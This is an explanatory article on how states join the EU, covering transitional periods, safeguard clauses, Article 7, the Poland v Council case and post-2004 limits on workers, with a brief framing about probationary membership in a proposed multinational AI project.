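# Transitional periods and safeguard clauses in EU accession treaties, and probationary membership of a joint AI project

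## How a state joins the EU and what membership gives it

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, which share a single market, common institutions and a large body of law. A state joins by concluding an accession treaty with all the existing members, and becomes a member on the date the treaty sets. Every enlargement has delayed some of the new members' rights and duties until several years after entry. The treaties signed since 2003 also let the EU restrict certain rights of a new member that fails to keep its commitments.

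In late 2026 EU governments were arguing over whether a state can be a member and still be on probation. According to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă. Ce reguli noi pregătește UE pentru Muntenegru*, the next accession treaty, with Montenegro, may include a probation of ten years or more, during which the country could lose its vote for a serious breach of EU values. Montenegro's president, Jakov Milatović, welcomes guarantees on the rule of law but rules out joining without a vote. He says in Calea Europeană's *Președintele Muntenegrului sprjină măsurile de apărare a statului de drept* that his country is negotiating for the same rights and obligations as every current member.

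The same question arises for a joint AI project, a proposed organisation in which several states would develop advanced AI together and share control and benefits. Its founders might want a trial period for new members because a government that proves unreliable after receiving technical secrets and a vote can keep the secrets and go on voting.

### From application to entry

Any European state that respects the EU's values may apply to join. It sends its application to the Council, where one minister from each government votes, and the Council asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, for an opinion. If the opinion is favourable, the heads of state or government, meeting as the European Council, may make the applicant a candidate. Both this decision and the Council's later decision to open negotiations must be unanimous, as the European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union*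 explains.

The negotiations cover the acquis, the body of EU law and obligations that a new member must accept. For the talks, the EU divides it into more than thirty chapters (taxation is one, judicial reform and fundamental rights another). The Commission compares the candidate's laws with each chapter, and the EU sets benchmarks for the candidate to meet. The rules themselves are not negotiable, so the candidate bargains mostly over timing and money. No chapter closes until every EU government is satisfied with the candidate's progress, according to the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*, and the talks end only when every chapter has closed.

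The agreed terms then go into the accession treaty. The European Parliament must consent and the Council must approve unanimously before anyone signs. After signature, the candidate and every existing member ratify the treaty under their own constitutions, by parliamentary vote or referendum. *The accession treaty to the European Union*, a paper from the Jacques Delors Institute in Paris, stresses that one failed ratification is enough to block entry. Norway signed in 1972 and again in 1994, and ratification failed both times.

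Between signature and entry the state is an "acceding country". Its representatives sit in EU bodies as observers, who may speak but have no vote. So the ordinary procedure does contain a kind of trial membership, though it comes before entry and lasts only as long as ratification takes. For the three most recent enlargements that was between one and two years, by the Jacques Delors Institute's count:

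| Signature | Entry | New members | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2003 | 1 May 2004 | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | 381 |
| 25 April 2005 | 1 January 2007 | Bulgaria, Romania | 616 |
| 9 December 2011 | 1 July 2013 | Croatia | 570 |

The ten states in the first row are Cyprus, Malta and eight central and eastern European states known as the EU-8. Bulgaria and Romania, known as the EU-2, had hoped to join at the same time, but their reforms had moved too slowly.

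No country has joined the EU since Croatia. Montenegro applied in December 2008, began negotiating in June 2012 and by late 2026 had provisionally closed 25 of its 33 negotiating chapters. Libnanews' *Montenegro* (2026) describes the Commission's indicative timetable, under which the parties would sign the accession treaty in June 2027. Montenegro's government wants the country to join in 2028, which would leave at most eighteen months for the 27 member states and Montenegro to ratify it.

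### The Act of Accession and the acquis

The accession treaty signed in Athens in 2003 has only three articles, which do little more than admit the ten states, require ratification and list the languages (Van Elsuwege, 2005, *The Treaty of Accession and Differentiation in the EU*). The substantive terms are in the attached Act of Accession, which has 62 articles, 18 annexes and 10 protocols, about 4,800 pages in all. The Act sets out the adjustments to the EU's own institutions, such as seats in Parliament and votes in the Council, and every temporary exception, country by country. One annex deals with Lithuania alone, and the Act covers even the fat content of Lithuanian drinking milk. A Final Act adds 44 declarations, which are not binding but help the courts interpret the rest.

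An Act of Accession has the same legal rank as the EU's founding treaties. Unless the Act provides otherwise, governments can change it only through the procedure for revising those treaties, which requires the agreement of every member, including the new one. Existing members that want trial conditions therefore have to write them into the Act before they sign.

EU law normally applies in full to a new member from the first day. In the draft *Treaty of Accession* that negotiators circulated before the Athens signing, Article 2 makes the treaties and all existing EU acts binding on the new members "from the date of accession". Article 10 allows the exceptions listed in the Act "as a transitional measure", and everything else applies at once. The 2004 entrants also could not opt out of a policy permanently, as the United Kingdom had done with the euro. Van Elsuwege reports that observers saw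 this as a double standard.

### What a member gets

Membership opens the single market to a state's firms and lets its citizens live and work in the other member states. It also brings money, chiefly farm payments and funds for poorer regions. The sums are large enough to matter in national politics. According to the European Parliament's *Breaches of EU values*, the EU was still withholding €18 billion from Hungary in November 2025 over the state of its courts and other rule-of-law failings.

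Membership also gives a state a vote in the Council, which passes about 80% of EU legislation by qualified majority. This requires the support of at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must oppose a measure to block it, so three cannot do so however large they are. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign-policy chief, at least 72% of the states (20 of 27) must support it, and the population threshold stays at 65%. These are the current rules according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

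Some decisions require unanimity, so any government can veto them, although an abstention does not block them. The Council of the EU's *How does the Council vote?* lists among them decisions on foreign and security policy, the EU's long-term budget, the harmonisation of indirect taxes, and enlargement.

A small entrant has far more power under unanimity than under qualified-majority voting, and its veto is what worries the older members. Montenegro has about 630,000 inhabitants, roughly 0.14% of the EU's population of some 450 million. In a qualified-majority vote it would count as one state in 28 and add almost nothing to the population total. Under unanimity it could block all 27 other members, as Germany can, including when the next candidate's treaty came up for approval.

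### Why leverage falls at entry

Any existing member can block a candidate when the Council opens talks, when it opens or closes each negotiating chapter, at signature and at ratification. Members do not always use this power for the common good. North Macedonia waited years for its talks to begin, mainly because of a dispute with Bulgaria over identity, language and history. Still, the veto gets candidate governments to pass laws they would not otherwise pass. The handling of the new safeguards for Montenegro shows how lopsided the relationship is. Vesti.bg's *ЕС затяга правилата за новите членки* reports that Montenegro's government may not negotiate them and must either accept the text or give up membership. An unnamed senior EU official told Euronews that safeguards had always been somewhat one-sided.

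Most of this power disappears on the day of entry. The other members have already granted what the candidate wanted, and the EU treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member. The new member also gains a veto, which it can trade for favours or use to protect itself. This argument about incentives does not show that new members actually slide back. Poland and Hungary, the usual examples, joined in 2004 and did not face proceedings over EU values until 2017 and 2018. By then, the three years in which the Commission could first invoke a safeguard clause against them were long over.

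After a state joins, the EU is left with two tools that apply to every member. The more routine one is the infringement proceeding. If the Commission thinks that a member has broken EU law, it sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion with a deadline, and then takes the state to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A state that ignores the judgment can face a second case and a fine. Van Elsuwege points out that the Commission can start a proceeding only after a breach has occurred, whereas some safeguard clauses let it act on an imminent risk. Infringement cases also deal with breaches one at a time, and the state keeps its vote throughout.

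The other tool, Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, can take the vote away. It has three steps, with these thresholds in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*:

1. One third of the member states, the European Parliament or the Commission proposes a finding that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. The Council hears the accused state and decides by four fifths of its members, with Parliament's consent.
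2. One third of the member states or the Commission proposes a finding that a serious and persistent breach exists. The European Council must agree unanimously, again with Parliament's consent.
3. The Council may then, by qualified majority, suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote. The state's obligations stay in force.

The accused state takes no part in these votes, as European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* explains. But at the second step, one friendly government can block the decision against it.

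No case has reached the stage of sanctions, neither the one the Commission began against Poland in 2017 nor the one Parliament began against Hungary in 2018, according to *ЗМІ* (LB.ua, 2026). The Polish case ended in 2024, after voters replaced the government. The Hungarian case was still at the first step in November 2026, seven months after Péter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán in an election, and Parliament was due to vote in December on dropping it.

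Withholding money may have had more effect. Magyar's government had changed over a hundred laws by November 2026, and the EU had released billions in return, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian opponent of Orbán in the European Parliament, argues that his system collapsed because the funds stopped in 2022. But he didn't lose office until 2026, and many other things could have contributed in those four years.

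### Sorting the exceptions

There are many special terms for new members, and lawyers name them inconsistently. They can be classified by whether the restriction is certain from the outset or depends on something going wrong, and by whether it ends on a set date or only when somebody meets a condition.

| | Ends on a date | Ends on a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Transitional periods | Entry to the Schengen area and the euro; the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism |
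| Contingent | General economic safeguard; postponement clause; institutional safeguard (proposed) | Internal-market safeguard; justice safeguard |

A transitional period is a time-limited exception fixed in the Act of Accession. For up to seven years, for instance, Lithuania could keep its own rules on who may buy farmland. The best-known case, the 2+3+2 formula for restricting workers from the EU-8, is a slightly less clear example, because the restrictions could last up to seven years but an old member state could use the last two only if its labour market faced serious disturbance.

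Schengen is the area in which members have abolished checks at their common borders. Its rules bound the 2004 entrants from the first day, but the checks between them and the older members were to stay until the Council, after an inspection, decided unanimously to lift them. The duties therefore came before the benefit, and Poland had to require visas from Ukrainians while its own citizens still showed their papers at the German border. The euro worked similarly, but entry depended on economic criteria instead of an inspection. Under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), the Commission monitored courts and corruption in Bulgaria and Romania. The CVM did not itself withhold any right, but it was also certain from the start and had no set end date. It began in 2007 and closed in September 2023.

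Safeguard and postponement clauses apply only if problems arise, so they may never be used. Under the general economic safeguard, an old or new member could ask the Commission for temporary protection during the first three years. The Commission had Polish farming in mind as one possible case. The postponement clause would have let the EU delay Bulgaria's or Romania's entry by a year if either had been plainly unready.

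Under the internal-market safeguard, the Commission had three years to impose a measure on a new member that had broken a commitment, for example on food safety, but the measure could last until the member fulfilled the commitment. The justice safeguard worked the same way. It allowed the Commission, for example, to release other members from recognising a new member's criminal judgments.

The institutional safeguard proposed for Montenegro belongs in the cell for contingent devices that end on a date, because the power to use it would lapse after ten years, or fifteen with an extension. Unlike the earlier safeguards in that cell, which concerned the economy, the internal market and cooperation between courts, it could affect a member's vote.

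## Transitional periods: rights and duties delayed after entry

The European Union's 2003 Act of Accession (*Act concerning the conditions of accession of the Czech Republic* and nine other states) has ten annexes of transitional periods, one for each entrant. The entries cover subjects as different as sewage and second homes, but most have a similar structure.

### The parts of a transitional period

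Poland's exception on investor compensation is short and has all the usual parts. EU law requires every member to have a scheme that pays small investors at least €20,000 if an investment firm fails. The Polish annex, the European Union's *List referred to in Article 24 of the Act of Accession* (2003), suspended that minimum until 31 December 2007. Poland had to guarantee at least €7,000 in 2004, €11,000 in 2005, €15,000 in 2006 and €19,000 in 2007. During this period, any other member could bar a Polish investment firm's branch from operating on its territory unless the branch joined a local scheme to cover the difference.

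The Polish transitional period therefore had a suspended rule (the €20,000 minimum), a beneficiary (the Polish firms that would have had to pay for more cover), an end date, a series of intermediate steps, and some protection for the other members. The full minimum applied automatically on 1 January 2008, with no inspection or vote required. If the Polish government had not been ready by then, it would have been in breach of EU law, as any other member would be, and the Commission could have started an infringement proceeding.

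Some exceptions have no intermediate steps. Polish marketing licences for medicines that fell short of EU standards stayed valid until the end of 2008 at the latest, and in return the other members did not have to recognise them. Other exceptions prevent progress from being reversed. Poland's existing co-operative banks could operate with less capital than EU law required. The minimum was €300,000 until the end of 2005 and €500,000 for the next two years, but a bank that had built up more could not let its capital fall again.

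Unless the Act provided for an extension, prolonging a transitional period required a treaty revision. Neither the older members nor Poland could therefore act alone to extend an exception that suited them.

### Exceptions that the entrants asked for

Candidates mostly asked for more time where compliance was expensive or politically painful. EU law requires towns to collect and treat their waste water, which is expensive, and Poland could not build the plants by 2004. It agreed instead to targets that rose in stages from 2005. *The National Programme for Municipal Waste Water Treatment*, by Poland's water authority, KZGW, gives the last two targets. The 1,165 urban areas that produced 91% of the biodegradable pollution had to comply by the end of 2013, and the rest, presumably smaller towns, by the end of 2015.

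Opening land markets was painful for the new members, because free movement of capital lets any EU citizen buy a field or a holiday home in any member state, and their land was cheap. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) lists the exceptions by country. Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia could each restrict foreign purchases of farmland and forest for seven years. For several of them, the Act let the Commission add up to three years at the country's request if the land market faced serious disturbance. The Commission did so for Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia, whose restrictions ran until 2014. Poland got twelve years from the start. Five of these countries, including Poland, could also restrict purchases of second homes for five years. Slovenia took no fixed period, but for up to seven years it could invoke the general economic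 safeguard if its property market ran into trouble.

A deal in March 2002 gave Poland twelve years in which to restrict foreign purchases of farmland. The Western Producer's *Poland agrees to land sales* attributes the country's sensitivity about land to its long domination by stronger neighbours and to fears that rich western Europeans would rush to buy it. Foreigners who wanted to farm the land themselves could buy it sooner, after living in Poland and leasing land there for three years. The wait was seven years in eight western and northern provinces, much of which had been German before 1945. Poland also could not treat buyers from other member states worse than it had on the day it signed the treaty.

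The period ended on schedule in 2016. Since then, buyers from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland have not needed a ministerial permit for Polish farmland, according to Rödl & Partner's *Purchase of real property*, a law firm's guide. But in spring 2016 Poland's parliament also reserved most farmland purchases for individual farmers, whatever their nationality. When a transitional period ends, a country must stop treating other EU citizens worse than its own, but it can still introduce restrictions that apply to everyone.

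### Exceptions that the older members imposed

The older members used transitional periods to postpone rights that the entrants wanted. They could keep workers from the EU-8 out of their labour markets for up to seven years. They could also bar lorry firms based in most of the new members from carrying goods between places inside another country for up to five years. And they phased in direct payments, the income support that the EU pays to farmers.

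Poland strongly contested the last of these. It offered several times to adopt all the EU's rules on farm markets from the day it joined if its farmers received the full benefits of the farm policy, including direct payments. The European Court of Justice's *Republic of Poland v Council of the European Union* (2007) records that the Commission advised against full payments at entry in January 2002, the member states adopted the same position in October, and their position prevailed at the Copenhagen summit in December.

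The table lists every step in the Act, with the later years for Bulgaria and Romania taken from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1782/2003* (2003). The last column shows the payment, excluding national top-ups, to a farm that would receive €10,000 a year at the full rate.

| Share of the full rate | 2004 entrants | Bulgaria and Romania | Payment to the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
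| 25% | 2004 | 2007 | €2,500 |
| 30% | 2005 | 2008 | €3,000 |
| 35% | 2006 | 2009 | €3,500 |
| 40% | 2007 | 2010 | €4,000 |
| 50% | 2008 | 2011 | €5,000 |
| 60% | 2009 | 2012 | €6,000 |
| 70% | 2010 | 2013 | €7,000 |
| 80% | 2011 | 2014 | €8,000 |
| 90% | 2012 | 2015 | €9,000 |
| 100% | from 2013 | from 2016 | €10,000 |

Over the nine years before it reached the full rate, the farm received €48,000 instead of €90,000, a loss of €42,000, or a little more than four years' full payments. These figures assume a constant full rate of €10,000 a year. Each percentage actually applied to what farmers in the older member states received that year, so a reform that cut their payments would have cut the Polish farm's too.

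New members could add their own top-ups to farmers' EU payments if the Commission agreed. Under one of the two formulas, a government could raise payments to 55% of the full rate in 2004, 60% in 2005 and 65% in 2006, and from 2007 it could add up to 30 percentage points to the EU's share. A farm with the largest top-up would have reached the full rate in 2010, three years early, though a poorer country's treasury would have paid part of the cost.

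Some duties were also delayed. Farmers in the older member states had to follow rules on the environment, health and animal welfare to receive their full payments. New members that used a simplified payment scheme could exempt their farmers from these rules until the end of 2008 and then phase the rules in by 2011.

The Commission justified the schedule by arguing that full payments would slow the restructuring of farming in the new members and raise farmers' incomes out of line with their neighbours'. Money must have mattered too. A November 2002 statement in the records of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2002), places the schedule "within a framework of financial stability" and says that no significant effect on farming in the existing member states is expected.

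The entrants' contributions to the EU budget had no comparable schedule. The Act counted two thirds of their economic output for 2004 because they were members for only eight months of that year. It also granted Czechia, Cyprus, Malta and Slovenia a total of almost €1 billion, at 1999 prices, in "temporary budgetary compensation" for the first three years.

In June 2026, the Commission proposed a financial package for Montenegro under which the country would take part fully in EU policies and the EU budget, as both a recipient and a contributor. The package includes a "structured transition" from pre-accession aid to ordinary EU funds, according to European Western Balkans' *European Commission adopts financial package for Montenegro’s EU accession* (2026). The Council still had to negotiate the terms with Montenegro.

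### Poland v Council

Poland signed the accession treaty in April 2003. In September, before Poland had joined, the EU reformed its farm policy and created new direct payments for growers of nuts and energy crops, and extra money for dairy farmers. The Act of Accession had been drafted before these payments existed, so it was unclear whether farmers in the new member states would get them in full or start at 25% of the full rate.

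Article 23 of the Act let the Council, acting unanimously, "adapt" the farm provisions if a change in EU rules made that necessary, even before the new members joined. In its proposal for such a decision, the European Commission (2003) started from the principle that the entrants should keep the terms they had negotiated. It then proposed the same percentages for all direct payments, including new ones. Poland objected in writing at every stage but had no vote. The Council adopted the decision on 22 March 2004, less than six weeks before Poland became a member.

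Poland sued that June, backed by Latvia, Lithuania and Hungary. It mainly argued that the Council had used a technical power to impose a new restriction. Poland read the Act as phasing in only the payments on a list attached to the farm regulation of the time. The European Court of Justice disagreed. It found that the regulation had a general definition of direct payments, that the list merely gave examples, and that the negotiators had meant to phase in all direct payments. The judges added that if only the older payments had started at 25%, farmers would have had a reason to abandon the crops they covered for crops that earned the full payment.

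Poland lost because, on the Court's reading of the Act, the Council had changed nothing. The Court did limit the Council's power, however, by holding that an adaptation may not affect the scope of the Act's farm provisions or substantially alter their content. This limit protects every acceding country, since the existing members can legislate without that country between signature and entry.

Poland also argued that the decision discriminated against its farmers, because the same principles should have applied to them as to everyone else from the day of entry. EU law forbids treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. The Court found it undisputed that farming in the new members was "radically different" from farming in the old ones, and held that this justified introducing the payments gradually. Polish farmers were therefore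 not in a comparable situation, and the Court rejected the claim.

That reasoning is a rather thin basis to build on. The Court did not ask how different farming had to be, or for how long the difference could justify lower payments, and the schedule included no review of whether the restructuring had taken place. Polish farmers had also been competing in the same single market as French ones since May 2004. The Council had argued more broadly that any discrimination came from the Act itself, which has the same legal rank as the treaties, but the judges found no need to consider that argument. So the case supports delaying a right for new members when their circumstances differ in a way that is relevant to that right. It concerned payments rather than voting rights, and it does not settle whether a restriction could be permanent.

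Poland's last complaint, that the Council had broken the bargain in bad faith, failed for the same reason as its main argument. The Court dismissed the whole case in October 2007, when payments in the new members stood at 40%.

### Fixed dates and open conditions

Polish farmers knew in 2003 that they would reach the full rate of EU direct payments in 2013. The Act sets no end date for the euro or the Schengen area. Each new member must qualify separately, and Poland still does not use the euro.

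Under Article 4, the 2004 entrants joined the economic and monetary union at once but "with a derogation", meaning without the euro. To adopt the euro, a country has to meet targets for inflation, public finances, interest rates and exchange-rate stability, and the Council then decides by qualified majority. Lithuania failed in 2006 because its inflation was a tenth of a percentage point too high, and it did not adopt the euro until 2015. But a country can also choose to delay, because it must first spend two years in an exchange-rate mechanism that no government has to join. Czechia, Hungary and Poland have stayed out of the mechanism, so their long wait is not evidence that the older members are keeping them out.

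Under Article 3, the governments already in the Schengen area and the government of the country that wants to join vote after the inspection, and the vote must be unanimous. To help seven of the 2004 entrants prepare, the Act gave them lump sums for border posts, equipment and training, totalling about €858 million at 1999 prices.

| New members | Joined the EU | Joined Schengen | Adopted the euro |
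|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | May 2004 | December 2007 | 2007 |
| Malta | May 2004 | December 2007 | 2008 |
| Cyprus | May 2004 | still outside at the end of 2025 | 2008 |
| Slovakia | May 2004 | December 2007 | 2009 |
| Estonia | May 2004 | December 2007 | 2011 |
| Latvia | May 2004 | December 2007 | 2014 |
| Lithuania | May 2004 | December 2007 | 2015 |
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | May 2004 | December 2007 | not adopted |
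| Bulgaria | January 2007 | 2024 (air and sea), 2025 (land) | 2026 |
| Romania | January 2007 | 2024 (air and sea), 2025 (land) | not adopted |
| Croatia | July 2013 | January 2023 | 2023 |

Nine of the ten 2004 entrants joined Schengen within four years, before most of their land exceptions ended. An open condition can therefore be quicker than a fixed period. It also protects the other members better. Once the internal checks are gone, a badly guarded external border affects every member, and a fixed date would have removed the checks even if the new border guards were not ready.

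Bulgaria and Romania's entry into the Schengen area shows how badly such delays can turn out. EU evaluators found both countries technically ready in 2011, but the Dutch and Finnish governments refused to admit them that year, partly to press for judicial reform. At a meeting in December 2022, ministers admitted Croatia but turned down Bulgaria and Romania, because Austria objected over irregular migration and the Netherlands still had doubts about Bulgaria. Checks at the land borders ended only in January 2025, eighteen years after the two countries joined the EU and nine years after their farmers became entitled to full direct payments. Even counted from 2011, the wait was longer than the twelve years for which Poland could restrict foreign purchases of its farmland.

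A transitional period ends on its set date unless somebody decides to extend it, whereas a country stays outside Schengen until every government already inside agrees to admit it. Where the Act allowed an extension for farmland, it capped the extension at three years. Any one government can block entry to Schengen for reasons unrelated to the inspection, and Article 3 sets no deadline for the vote.

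## Limits on workers from new member states after 2004, 2007 and 2013

Each old member state could decide for itself whether to keep workers from the new members out of its labour market, for up to seven years. The EU applied this rule to the EU-8 from 2004, to Bulgaria and Romania from 2007 and to Croatia from 2013.

### How the seven years came about

Germany and Austria had asked for seven years of restrictions. In December 2000 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, called for at least that long, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission feels that German proposal for "flexible" transition periods* (2000). Austria's government stressed that the country had 1,256 kilometres of border with four of the candidates, according to Agence Europe's *Austria explains the reason for its request for transitional mechanisms*. Hönekopp and Werner (2000) of the Institute for Employment Research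 described a fear in Germany that a wave of newcomers could overwhelm the labour market.

In March 2001 the Commission sent the member states a paper with five options, ranging from free movement on the day of entry to none for a set period. Lobjakas (2001) reported for RFE/RL that by mid-March the governments had cut the list to three, mainly under German and Austrian pressure.

On 11 April 2001 the Commission proposed that workers from the new member states should generally wait five years for free movement, and that any existing member state could extend the wait by two years. The European Commission (2001) argued that regions expecting many new workers needed time to adjust, and that giving them this time would help to secure "the widest possible public acceptance of enlargement". The proposal exempted Cyprus and Malta, whose citizens would be free to work anywhere in the EU from the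 first day of membership. The candidates had so far rejected any limits on their workers, according to RFE/RL (2001).

In May the governments softened the proposal by splitting the five years into two and three, so that an old member that wanted the full five would have to decide again after two (Goldner Lang, 2007, *Transitional Arrangements in the Enlarged European Union*). Germany and Austria also wanted controls on self-employed building workers, Taylor (2001) reported that month, and they eventually won the right to limit some services.

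The candidates then gave way. Hungary, Latvia and Slovakia accepted the formula in June 2001, Poland in December, and Estonia, the last of the EU-8, in March 2002. Goldner Lang, a law professor in Zagreb, thinks immigration quotas would have been fairer and provoked less talk of second-class membership. Quotas would still have treated Polish applicants worse than Portuguese ones, but they would have opened every member state's labour market to some Poles from the start.

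### The three phases

The European Commission's *The impact of free movement of workers* (2008) describes the rules for the EU-8 and the EU-2 as "essentially identical". Croatia's rules followed the same pattern.

| Phase | EU-8 | EU-2 | Croatia | What an old member had to do to keep its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | to 30 April 2006 | to 31 December 2008 | to 30 June 2015 | Nothing |
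| Next three years | to 30 April 2009 | to 31 December 2011 | to 30 June 2018 | Notify the Commission |
| Last two years | to 30 April 2011 | to 31 December 2013 | to 30 June 2020 | Notify the Commission, on the ground of serious labour-market disturbance or the threat of it |

In the first phase each old member applied its own law. It could require work permits, set quotas or let everyone in, and it did not have to notify the Commission formally, according to Out-Law News' *Free movement of workers after EU enlargement*. A government that opened its labour market did so under national law and could therefore reverse the decision. The British government announced in December 2002 that it would open its labour market, but it also gave itself the power to exclude nationals of any of the eight countries. Any old member could impose or restore limits until the end of April 2006 without asking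 permission, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *European Union (Accessions) Act 2003 Explanatory Notes* (2003).

Before the two years ended, the Commission had to report on how the limits were working and the Council had to review them. The review could not lift any restrictions. After the review, each government told the Commission whether it would continue its limits. If a government sent no notice, EU law on free movement applied automatically. *Commission report on transitional arrangements regarding free movement of workers from Croatia* confirms that, for Croatia, notification was the only condition for the second phase and no EU institution would review the decision.

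During the second phase, an old member state could open its labour market at any time. The new members could request one further review. The EU-8 did so in September 2008, and Bulgaria and Romania did so in June 2011.

The last phase was meant to be exceptional. An old member could use it only "in case of serious disturbances of its labour market or threat thereof", according to the Romanian annex in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Documents concerning the accession of the Republic of Bulgaria and Romania* (2005). The annex sets no unemployment rate or other threshold, and each government judged for itself whether it met the test. The European Commission's *Functioning of the Transitional Arrangements on Free Movement of Workers* (2011) accepts that a notification extended the limits without the Commission's assent. The Commission said only that it expected governments to supply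 data and convincing arguments, not just cite their unemployment rate. It also pointed out that the Court of Justice reads exceptions to free movement strictly, so it could presumably have taken a government with a hopeless case to court.

The test did not stop Germany and Austria, the two governments that had wanted the limits most, from restricting workers from the EU-8 for seven years. Both had asked for a period of that length in 2000, before the Commission made its proposal.

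### What the old members could not restrict

An old member could not make its rules stricter than they had been when the accession treaty was signed. It also had to give workers from the new members priority over workers from outside the EU. For example, a German employer who could not find a German worker, or one from another state that was a member before May 2004, had to consider a Pole before a Ukrainian. Goldner Lang cites a warning that this priority depended on employment offices telling people in the new member states about vacancies.

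The limits covered only access to a job. Once an employer had legally hired someone from a new member state, EU law on equal pay, working conditions, dismissal, and tax and social advantages applied in full, as the European Commission's *Report on the Functioning of the Transitional Arrangements* (2006) explains. A worker who had been legally admitted to a country's labour market for an unbroken twelve months could take any job in that country, even if they had started before their own country joined the EU. The worker lost this right by voluntarily leaving that country's labour market, and it did not extend to other member states with limits.

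The rules for families were less generous. If a worker had already been admitted for at least twelve months, a spouse or dependent child living with him on the day of accession could work at once. A spouse who arrived later had to wait for eighteen months of residence or until the third year after accession, whichever came first. Goldner Lang finds this hard to justify, because the worker had the same rights whether his twelve months fell before or after accession.

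New members could restrict workers from any state that restricted theirs. Hungary, Poland and Slovenia did so in 2004. Slovenia stopped in May 2006 and Poland in January 2007, while Hungary continued. These measures had little practical effect because few people were moving east for work. Goldner Lang suggests, however, that reciprocity made the limits politically easier for the candidates to accept. Bulgaria and Romania never imposed reciprocal restrictions, but Croatia applied them to all thirteen states that were restricting Croatians in 2015.

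Students, pensioners and the self-employed could move freely from the first day. Posted workers, whose employer at home sent them abroad temporarily to carry out a contract, generally could too. Germany and Austria had seen that firms could use posting to get round the limits, and the Act let them restrict it in listed trades for as long as they restricted ordinary employment. Germany's list covered construction, industrial cleaning and interior decorating. Austria's was longer and included security work, stone-cutting and home nursing. Both governments could decide for themselves when a trade faced serious disturbance, and only had to notify the Commission.

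Even so, because the limits applied to employees but not to the self-employed, people had a reason to relabel their work. At a meeting in September 2005, officials and representatives of employers and unions acknowledged that the limits might have encouraged an exceptionally high influx of posted workers and of people claiming to be self-employed. Employers and unions also complained of fictitious subcontracting and undeclared work. The same thing seems to have happened after later enlargements. In Austria the number of self-employed Croatians rose by 772, or 56%, between 2013 and 2014, while the number of Croatian employees rose by 2,023, or 10%. Some of those 772 may have wanted their own businesses anyway.

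### Who opened, and when

At each enlargement, every existing member state could restrict workers from the new members. The 2004 entrants therefore gained the right to restrict Bulgarians and Romanians in 2007, while their own workers, except those from Malta and Cyprus, were still under restrictions.

| Date | Opened to the EU-8 | Opened to Bulgaria and Romania |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2004 | Ireland, Sweden, United Kingdom | |
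| 1 May 2006 | Finland, Greece, Portugal, Spain | |
| 27 July 2006 | Italy | |
| 1 January 2007 | | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| 1 May 2007 | Netherlands | |
| 1 November 2007 | Luxembourg | |
| 1 July 2008 | France | |
| 1 January 2009 | | Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Spain (which closed again to Romanians in July 2011) |
| 1 May 2009 | Belgium, Denmark | Denmark |
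| 1 May 2011 | Austria, Germany | |
| By 1 January 2014 | | Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, United Kingdom |

Only Sweden opened its labour market to both the EU-8 and the Bulgarians and Romanians on the day they joined. Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had let EU-8 workers in at once, kept limits on Bulgarians and Romanians. Some recent members also restricted workers from newer ones. Hungary and Malta restricted Bulgarians and Romanians in 2007, and Slovenia, Cyprus and Malta were among the thirteen states restricting Croatians in 2015. States could restrict Croatians until 30 June 2020 at the latest.

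Marek, a hypothetical Polish bricklayer, is looking for work in London or Munich. In May 2004 any London builder can hire him. He must register under a British government scheme, which counts workers from the EU-8 but does not keep them out.

Marek needs a work permit to take a job in Munich. Germany's rules from before enlargement normally required proof that the labour market needed the worker, and in principle they excluded people living abroad, with a few exceptions such as seasonal work. Germany may keep these rules for Marek but may not tighten them. A Polish building firm can't freely post him to a site in Munich, because construction is on Germany's list of restricted sectors. He may, however, move to Munich and work as a self-employed bricklayer.

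If Marek finds an employer in Germany who can get him a permit in 2004, and works without a break for a year, he can take any job there from 2005, but he has no such right in Austria. If he first looks for work in 2007, London is as open to him as before, but Germany has notified the Commission that it will keep its limits, so he still needs a permit there. By late 2008 Germany has begun to ease its limits for certain engineers, but not for bricklayers like Marek.

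In April 2011 Marek's position in Munich has barely changed. From 1 May he can take a job in either city on the same terms as a local applicant. A Romanian bricklayer with the same skills may have to wait until January 2014 for the same right in both cities.

### Spain opens to Romanians and closes again

Spain restricted Romanian workers for the first two years after accession and opened its labour market to them on 1 January 2009, when its economy was in recession. From then on, it had to apply EU law instead of its national rules, so it could not simply restore the old work permits.

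The rules on workers contain their own safeguard, separate from the three treaty-wide ones on the economy, the internal market and justice. A state that has opened its labour market can use it until the end of the seventh year after accession if it "undergoes or foresees" disturbances that could seriously threaten living standards or employment in a given region or occupation. The state explains the problem to the Commission and the other members and asks the Commission to suspend free movement. The Commission has two weeks to decide, and it sets the scope and duration of any suspension. Any member state then has two weeks to ask the Council to change or annul the decision, and the Council has another two weeks to vote by qualified majority. In urgent and exceptional cases, a government can suspend free movement first and send its reasons afterwards.

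A state that had opened its labour market was in a weaker position than one that never had. In the last two years of the transitional period, Germany could keep its limits on Romanian workers by notifying the Commission, while Spain needed the Commission's agreement to restore the limits it had given up. A cautious government therefore had some reason not to open early.

Spain used the urgent procedure on 22 July 2011 and restricted Romanian workers from that day. It argued that the summer farming season would draw in more workers while the Commission decided. On 28 July it sent the ordinary request, which asked for a suspension throughout the country and in every sector. The Commission agreed on 11 August.

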